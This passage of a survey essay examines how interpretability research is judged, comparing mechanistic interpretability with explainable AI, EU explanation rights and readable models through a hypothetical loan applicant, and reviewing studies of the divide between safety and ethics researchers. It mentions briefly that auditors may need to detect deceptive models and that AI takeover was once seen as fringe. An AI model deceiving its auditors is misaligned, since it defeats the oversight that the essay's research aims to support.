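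Much of the disagreement was about what the same observations meant. Lan and colleagues blame the confusion on differences in experimental method, but Stander and colleagues had deliberately copied the earlier setup. Researchers needed three papers even with every possible input, a tiny network and well-understood mathematics, none of which they would have with a large language model. Still, ordinary research corrected the mistake in under two years, because the first group had described its work well enough for others to repeat it.

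### Usefulness, auditing and common tests

In *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence*, a 2023 series of forum posts, Stephen Casper had already proposed a different way to judge explanations. He wanted researchers to show that their tools help engineers with practical tasks, such as finding a fault planted in a network. Lan and colleagues also cite him on cherry-picking, or demonstrating a method only on tasks or examples that suit it.

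DeepMind's test of autoencoders on harmful messages met Casper's standard, and its result changed the team's plans. It is hard to pass a practical test with only a plausible explanation. But a tool can be useful for reasons its makers have misunderstood, and it may then fail in new conditions. Lan and colleagues argue that practical success is not enough, because someone still has to define success. A steering method that succeeds on one benchmark may fail on the cases that matter after release.

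Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing. Peer review happens once, while useful criticism often appears later in forum comments, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers can't find it. They want a public platform for failed replications, partial results and corrections too small for a paper. Researchers would earn credit for these contributions, much as programmers do for contributing to shared software, and would also use the platform to debate guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulated.

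The platform would record which assumptions each claim depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, the platform would mark the claims that relied on it as doubtful and alert the people following those claims. This could have shown readers of the card-shuffling papers the disagreement as soon as it arose. But Lan and colleagues acknowledge that the plan needs active users and that they haven't recruited any yet. They point to successful standards in other fields, such as the minimum information that biologists should report about experiments on gene activity, but reporting that information is much less work than continually reviewing other researchers' work.

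Fazl Barez and Michael Lan worked on both this proposal and the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues, which offers a more immediate remedy, a common set of tests. The survey complains that researchers judge autoencoders by how well they copy activations, circuits by how much behavior they restore, and steering vectors by how much they change it, although people use all three to steer models. It recommends evaluating every method in five ways, which can be illustrated with the toy network:

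| Dimension | What it measures | Question about the toy network |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether importance scores match the effects of interventions | Attribution patching predicts that Weather will drop by 1.5 for "rain" without Neuron 1. Does it? (The real drop is 1.) |
| Completeness | How much of the behavior the explanation covers | Does it cover all seven possible messages, or only those with one word? |
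| Stability | Whether the finding survives changes that shouldn't matter | Would the method find the same features if someone ran it again with a different random seed? |
| Causal validity | Whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific | Does removing Neuron 1 affect only "rain"? (It also stops "goal" from reaching Sport.) |
| Human interpretability | Whether people understand the model better | Can a clerk who has read the explanation predict where "goal and invoice" will go? |

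To test causal validity, the survey recommends comparing a proposed circuit with random sets of components of the same size. To test human interpretability, it suggests measuring how much more accurately people predict the model's behavior when they have the explanation. The second test brings back the user studies that Doshi-Velez and Kim had recommended nine years earlier, to be used alongside the interventions that mechanistic researchers prefer.

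Barez and colleagues admit that running all five kinds of test may require too many resources for large studies, and that their thresholds for success may be arbitrary. The tests also might not have settled the card-shuffling dispute. Both explanations pointed to weights that mattered, and researchers found the experiment that best separated them by working out what one explanation predicted and the other did not. A researcher has to devise a new experiment of this kind for each pair of rival explanations.

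### Where the standards came from

Safety concerns influenced the demand for completeness most, because an auditor looking for deception can't ignore the 15% of a behavior that an explanation leaves out. Safety researchers also had a particular reason to ask for useful tools, since they wanted to use them on dangerous models soon. But engineers in other fields also ask for useful tools without expecting a catastrophe, and Lan and colleagues want better auditing for medicine and finance as well as for AI safety.

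Where people published also affected what they offered as evidence. Olah and Jermyn thought researchers could hardly work with so much data without custom, often interactive graphics, which Distill and the Transformer Circuits Thread could publish. Olah and Jermyn also believed scientists like summary statistics partly because familiar charts are easy to defend to colleagues. But Olah had co-founded Distill, so his views on evidence probably shaped the outlet at least as much as the reverse. The two ICML papers show that a conventional outlet didn't guarantee a correct explanation either.

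Researchers mostly adopted controls and interventions out of ordinary scientific caution, as with the 2018 tests on random networks and the causal method that Vig and colleagues borrowed. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* took its warning from brain imaging and received French public research funding.

Safety donors also funded some of this careful research. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledged grants from the Long-Term Future Fund and Open Philanthropy, and did part of their work at MATS. The networks they studied combine permutations and pose no danger, but the donors still supported a check of two earlier explanations. Nanda, a leading MATS mentor, had helped write one of them.

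## Questions and people left outside

A bank uses a neural network to decide on loans, and it turns someone down. The network takes in hundreds of details, but for applicants like this one its score behaves roughly like a simple formula:

Score = 2 × income − 3 × missed payments − debt

Income and debt are in tens of thousands of euros, and the bank lends to anyone who scores 2 or more. This applicant earns €30,000, has missed one payment and owes €20,000, so the score is 6 − 3 − 2 = 1. Several people might ask about the refusal:

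| Who asks | Question | An answer they could use |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit analyst | What does the network compute on the way to the score? | One group of neurons detects unstable income, and removing it raises the score |
| Explainable-AI researcher | Which details counted, and how much? | Income added 6, the missed payment took away 3 and the debt took away 2 |
| Regulator | Does the bank treat people lawfully, and who answers for it if not? | Approval rates for different groups, test records and the name of a responsible manager |
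| Applicant | Is this a mistake, and if not, what would change it? | The missed payment was someone else's, or: repay €10,000 and apply again |

The safety argument for interpretability mainly supports the work of circuit analysts. An analyst who traces how a network reaches a credit score is practicing, on an easier case, what an auditor would have to do with a deceptive model. Regulators also benefit if such audits become reliable. The person applying for credit benefits only indirectly, when an audit finds a fault and the bank corrects it.

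A community may ignore a question because its members think it is a bad question, because nobody will fund the research, or because other people are already working on it. A question that others are working on isn't undone science, so it matters who else took up the applicant's question.

### The right to an explanation

European law already gives the applicant some rights. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, people can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind a fully automated decision, and can contest the result. In one case, a phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract of €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice held in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to know which personal data the check had used, and how. Neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every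 step would be enough. The court suggested telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

That is a counterfactual explanation, which researchers in explainable AI had been developing for years. "Repay €10,000 and apply again" comes close to what the court described. Like the formula, a complete diagram of the network's circuits would probably fall short because the customer couldn't use it.

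Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 9 (Art. 72 — 94)*, adds a right that also covers decisions in which an employee has the final say but relies on an AI system. It applies to most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including judging whether a person is creditworthy. People who think such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

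The right was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 86*. That July, the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), postponing the obligations for high-risk systems. The new date for the listed uses is 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Banks welcomed the delay, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

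Article 86 is in the Act's section on remedies, separate from the obligations, so the right to an explanation may formally have started in August 2026. But a lender doesn't have to meet the rules on risk management, data governance and human oversight until December 2027, and following those rules would make a good explanation easier to produce. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR largely untouched, so the applicant can still use it.

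The European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that people who can't see how a company reached a decision can't detect errors or discrimination, or challenge an unfair result. Beyond a formal right to explanation, it asks the EU for guidelines that would ensure people can act on the explanations they get and would link those explanations to enforcement and redress.

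Lawmakers, judges and campaigners pursued the applicant's question, and researchers in explainable AI built tools to answer it. Mechanistic interpretability researchers mostly left that question to others. Amodei saw the laws on mortgage decisions as an obstacle and offered interpretability as a way to comply with them.

### Replacing the black box

The formula at the start only approximates the bank's network. If it is wrong about this applicant, they could repay €10,000 on the bank's advice and be refused again.

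In a widely cited 2019 paper, Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models simple enough to read. If an explanation matched a black box perfectly, it would be equivalent to the original model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it is wrong for one loan applicant in ten, no applicant can rely on it. By Rudin's argument, a bank with a simple formula that predicts repayment as well as a neural network does should use the formula to decide who gets a loan.

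Rudin argued that readable models are often accurate enough when the data are a table of meaningful facts. One of her examples was COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. COMPAS can draw on more than a hundred pieces of information, but Rudin and her colleagues found a model of about the same accuracy that consisted of three rules about age, sex and previous offenses. In a 2018 competition run by FICO, the company behind the best-known American credit score, entrants had to build a black box that predicted whether borrowers would repay, and then explain it. Rudin's team submitted a readable model instead, because it was about as accurate as the neural networks they had tried.

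A common reply is that nobody can write a short list of rules for raw images or text. Rudin and her colleagues answered this for images with a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photo with parts of stored photos. But other researchers later showed that such a network can treat two patches as alike when people see no resemblance.

Another reply comes from experiments in which Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked volunteers to estimate New York apartment prices with help from a model. Volunteers who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates, but no better at deciding when to follow them. Seeing the workings also made them worse at noticing the model's large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at. The applicant still benefits from a readable model, since a lawyer can check it line by line, but a loan officer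 who reads it may not catch its errors.

The mechanistic community had a technical reason to leave Rudin's program to others. Its members feared large language models most, and no readable model could do the same work. Some members did try to build networks that were easier to read from the start. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models in which nearly all the weights were zero, so that each circuit had few connections to trace. These models needed far more compute to train and run than ordinary ones of the same ability. Safety concerns led the community to choose language models, which it then had to study as black boxes because of the state of the technology.

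### A large literature with few tests on people

If the safety framing had pushed explainable AI aside, the number of papers on it should have fallen or at least stopped growing. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, and found the opposite:

| Search term | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable artificial intelligence | 934 | 1,274 | 1,963 |
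| Mechanistic interpretability | 3 | 9 | 23 |

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found about 85 papers on explainable AI for each one on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. They also found that papers on "interpretable machine learning" rose from 4 in 2014 to 960 in 2024. They warn that their search misses much mechanistic work because researchers published it on blogs and forums or didn't use the term. Even if the true number of mechanistic papers were ten times higher, there would still be more than eight times as many on explainable AI.

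The number of explainable AI papers doubled in two years while the mechanistic community was growing. This rules out the simplest version of the complaint, that explainable AI became undone science, though paper counts don't measure attention, money or talent.

A large literature may still not help the applicant. In *Multiplex coupling*, Aria, Cuccurullo and Spano (2026) tested a new way of mapping research fields on 3,629 English-language journal articles from 2017 to 2025 with explainable AI in the title. They sorted most of these by keyword into 29 topics, including cybersecurity, brain scans, satellite images, plant diseases and the strength of concrete. The articles draw on a few technical sources, such as Grad-CAM for images and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the inputs that produced it. Aria and colleagues conclude that explanation methods spread from these sources into one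 field of application after another.

Judging by their most characteristic keywords, none of the 29 topics is mainly about discrimination, legal rights or what a person can do after a refusal. The map leaves out conference papers, where much of the research on fairness appears, but it suggests that a typical article on explainable AI helps a doctor, an engineer or a security analyst check a prediction. Unlike them, the applicant didn't choose the model and can't switch it off.

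Few researchers have checked whether explanations help anyone. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) collected 18,254 papers that mentioned explainability or interpretability. Only 253 contained terms suggesting that people had helped evaluate a method, and 128 of those (0.7% of all the papers collected) reported a study with human participants.

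The search may have missed studies that described their participants in other words. Some papers also didn't need a human study, such as one by an engineer who uses SHAP to check a model of concrete. But even if Suh and colleagues found only a tenth of the human studies, the share of papers with one would still be about 7%. Many of the other papers presumably claimed or implied that their explanations would help people.

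The safety framing can't have caused this gap. Most of these researchers were outside the mechanistic community, and Doshi-Velez and Kim were already asking for more rigorous evaluation, including tests on people, in 2017. DARPA's program showed that such tests were possible when a funder required them. Without that requirement, researchers can choose a proxy score, which a computer can calculate overnight, over a test for which they have to recruit and pay participants and often wait for an ethics committee. Tests on people are the clearest case of undone science here, since several groups have called for them and few researchers carry them out. Mechanistic researchers rarely ran them either, but they were following a habit already common among explainable AI researchers.

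### Fairness

Suppose the bank approves 60% of applicants from one ethnic group and 40% from another. A regulator can see this gap from the decisions alone, but someone has to look further to find out why. The network may never receive anyone's ethnicity but may infer it from an address, so two applicants with the same finances could get different scores.

Interpretability can help here, as Vig and colleagues showed with gender bias in GPT-2. Olah and Marks also took up bias, but mainly as a test case for methods they wanted to use on other problems. Someone whose main concern is fairness would also want to know which definition of fair treatment the bank should meet, and who should choose it.

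Other researchers have studied those questions at length. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,770 papers from the two main conferences on AI ethics with 1,780 from safety laboratories and safety researchers. Discrimination and related harms were by far the most common subject in the ethics papers. "Recourse" was among the words that appeared almost only in those papers, while sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis appeared almost only in the safety papers. Both sets of papers raised concerns about models that nobody can interpret. The ethics papers focused more on explanations that were missing, unsuitable or impossible to act on, and the safety papers more on understanding, monitoring and controlling the model.

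Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh chose the ethics papers by conference and the safety papers mostly by laboratory or author, so their method guaranteed some difference between the groups. One of the two researchers classified every paper from its title and abstract. They found that the two sets of papers had become more alike over time, mainly because the safety papers had become more like the ethics papers. They caution that this may partly be because researchers now use AI to write, which makes their prose more similar.

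### The institutions around a model

Suppose the missed payment belongs to another person with the same name. Without that payment on file, the applicant would score 4 and get the loan. The network's arithmetic is correct, so a circuit analyst would find nothing wrong. The applicant needs a credit bureau that corrects its records and a bank employee with the time and authority to reverse the decision.

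In Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's comparison, research on letting affected people take part in decisions and on making institutions more transparent appeared only among the ethics papers. Definitions of mechanistic interpretability, including Ayonrinde and Jaburi's, leave out both topics. Mechanistic researchers' funders and teachers asked for ways to read networks, and the researchers had the skills to provide them. They didn't argue that research on participation or institutional transparency was worthless.

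This omission matters for safety as well as for loans. If an auditor finds that a company's new model is deceptive, someone still needs the power to stop its release, which better tools for reading activations would not provide. Safety researchers study the governance of advanced AI, but usually separately from interpretability.

### How far apart safety and ethics researchers are

Roytburg and Miller measure the division most directly in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers, from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, for 114 terms typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard papers that matched by chance. This left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 had only safety terms, 2,959 had only ethics terms and 609 had both. They labeled authors in the same way and drew a network linking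 coauthors.

Their main measure is homophily, the share of links that join people with the same label. It was 83.1% overall, but 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers. The overall figure can be higher than both of the others because a link between the groups counts against each of them but only once in the total. For example, these numbers of links would produce all three percentages:

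| Links | Number |
|---|---|
| Safety with safety | 277 |
| Ethics with ethics | 214 |
| Safety with ethics | 100 |

Of the 591 co-author links, 491 (83.1%) stay within a group. Of the 377 links that involve a safety researcher, 277 (73.5%) connect two safety researchers. If two groups of equal size chose co-authors at random, about half of all links would stay within a group, so the separation looks substantial.

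The two groups are also less connected to each other than chance would predict. A chain of at most five links connects the safety researcher to the ethics researcher in 16.9% of such pairs, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled at random.

Other results are weaker than they sound. Roytburg and Miller stress that the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest chains between the groups. But the figure is still 52.9% when the group labels are shuffled, so most of this concentration comes from a few people having many co-authors, whatever their subject.

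The method also tends to make co-authors look alike. If two people write a safety paper together, both gain safety terms, which makes each more likely to be labeled as safety. Shuffling the labels doesn't correct for this. Of the 4,564 authors in the network, who had each written at least two of the papers, 51% had used terms from both fields. The percentages above are exactly consistent with each other if every link counts as safety, ethics or a mixture of the two. That suggests the calculation either left these authors out or assigned them to one field, though they are the people most likely to connect the two.

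Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that co-authorship doesn't show who reads or cites whom, and that their labels simplify two complicated fields. They also left out preprints and had no data from online forums, where the mechanistic community did much of its early work. The study is good evidence that safety and ethics researchers usually write papers separately, but not that either group prevented the other from working. The two groups published almost the same number of papers.

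Roytburg and Miller trace the division to two complaints. Ethics researchers say that talk of future catastrophes distracts from harms happening now, often to people who already have little power. Engineers say that demands for justice or inclusion are too vague to build into a model. The loan case partly supports both complaints, since the applicant has a problem today and a programmer can't tell from "treat applicants justly" which weight to change. Roytburg and Miller propose combining the fields' methods, for instance by using mechanistic tools in bias audits.

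### What "AI safety" should cover

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) attribute part of the problem to the term "AI safety". They propose that a project belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems, whatever its size. Many safety researchers would accept this definition if asked, but in practice they often reserve the term for work on catastrophes that future systems might cause. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the definition matters because a field's boundaries affect what its members read, whom they work with and which experts politicians consult.

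Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that a narrow definition of safety misses what different harms have in common. A language model produces hate speech and bomb instructions for much the same reason, which is that both were in its training data. Most safety experiments also use current models, and the results often don't depend on which harm the researcher has in mind. Two papers could describe similar experiments, but only one might say that the results will help control more powerful systems. Harding and Kirk-Giannini worry that the safety community accepts that paper and overlooks the other. MATS fellows had to write research plans, and newcomers could learn from this kind of exercise how to write the paper that gets accepted.

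Their other argument is about how to organize the field. In one approach, people rank projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent. In another, people consider only projects aimed at future catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first approach to prevent more harm, because people using the second would reject some good projects without considering them. They recommend that companies stop having separate ethics and safety teams, and that funders support research that doesn't mention catastrophe.

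Even this broad definition might not include the applicant. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that research on recourse tries to help people understand and challenge decisions, and doesn't necessarily make the next decision less harmful. Someone can have a right to know why a bank refused them even if the refusal was correct. Research on who should hold power over AI, and on compensating people it has harmed, may also not count as safety research on their account. They don't think less of such work, but a wider safety community would still have needed researchers in law, ethics and explainable AI to take up the applicant's question.

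The comparison between the two ways of organizing research also depends on how well people can judge which projects prevent the most harm. If they judge well, choosing projects on that basis will prevent the most harm almost by definition. They often can't, especially for dangers that haven't happened yet. The possible victims of a future catastrophe can't yet complain to a regulator or have BEUC take up their case, as a refused applicant can, so a field that reserves money and jobs for that danger may protect work that an open competition would neglect. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that research on catastrophes would still get priority if it deserved it. They suspect it doesn't, but they don't estimate the harms on either side.

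Mechanistic researchers can add that every field has to choose what to study, and that catastrophic risk was the neglected subject when they chose it. In 2020 DARPA was already funding explainable AI, European law gave people some rights over automated decisions, and ethics researchers had two conferences of their own. But most academics still regarded the risk of an AI takeover as a fringe concern. An additional researcher could reasonably expect to make a bigger difference by studying how to detect a deceptive model than by writing another paper on saliency maps.

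This is a strong defense of the choice a few dozen people made in 2020. It weakened as the field grew, because a subject with hundreds of researchers, company laboratories and its own training programs is no longer neglected. It also doesn't apply to every alternative. A researcher looking for a neglected subject in 2025 could have tested explanations on people, which Suh and colleagues had found in only 128 papers.
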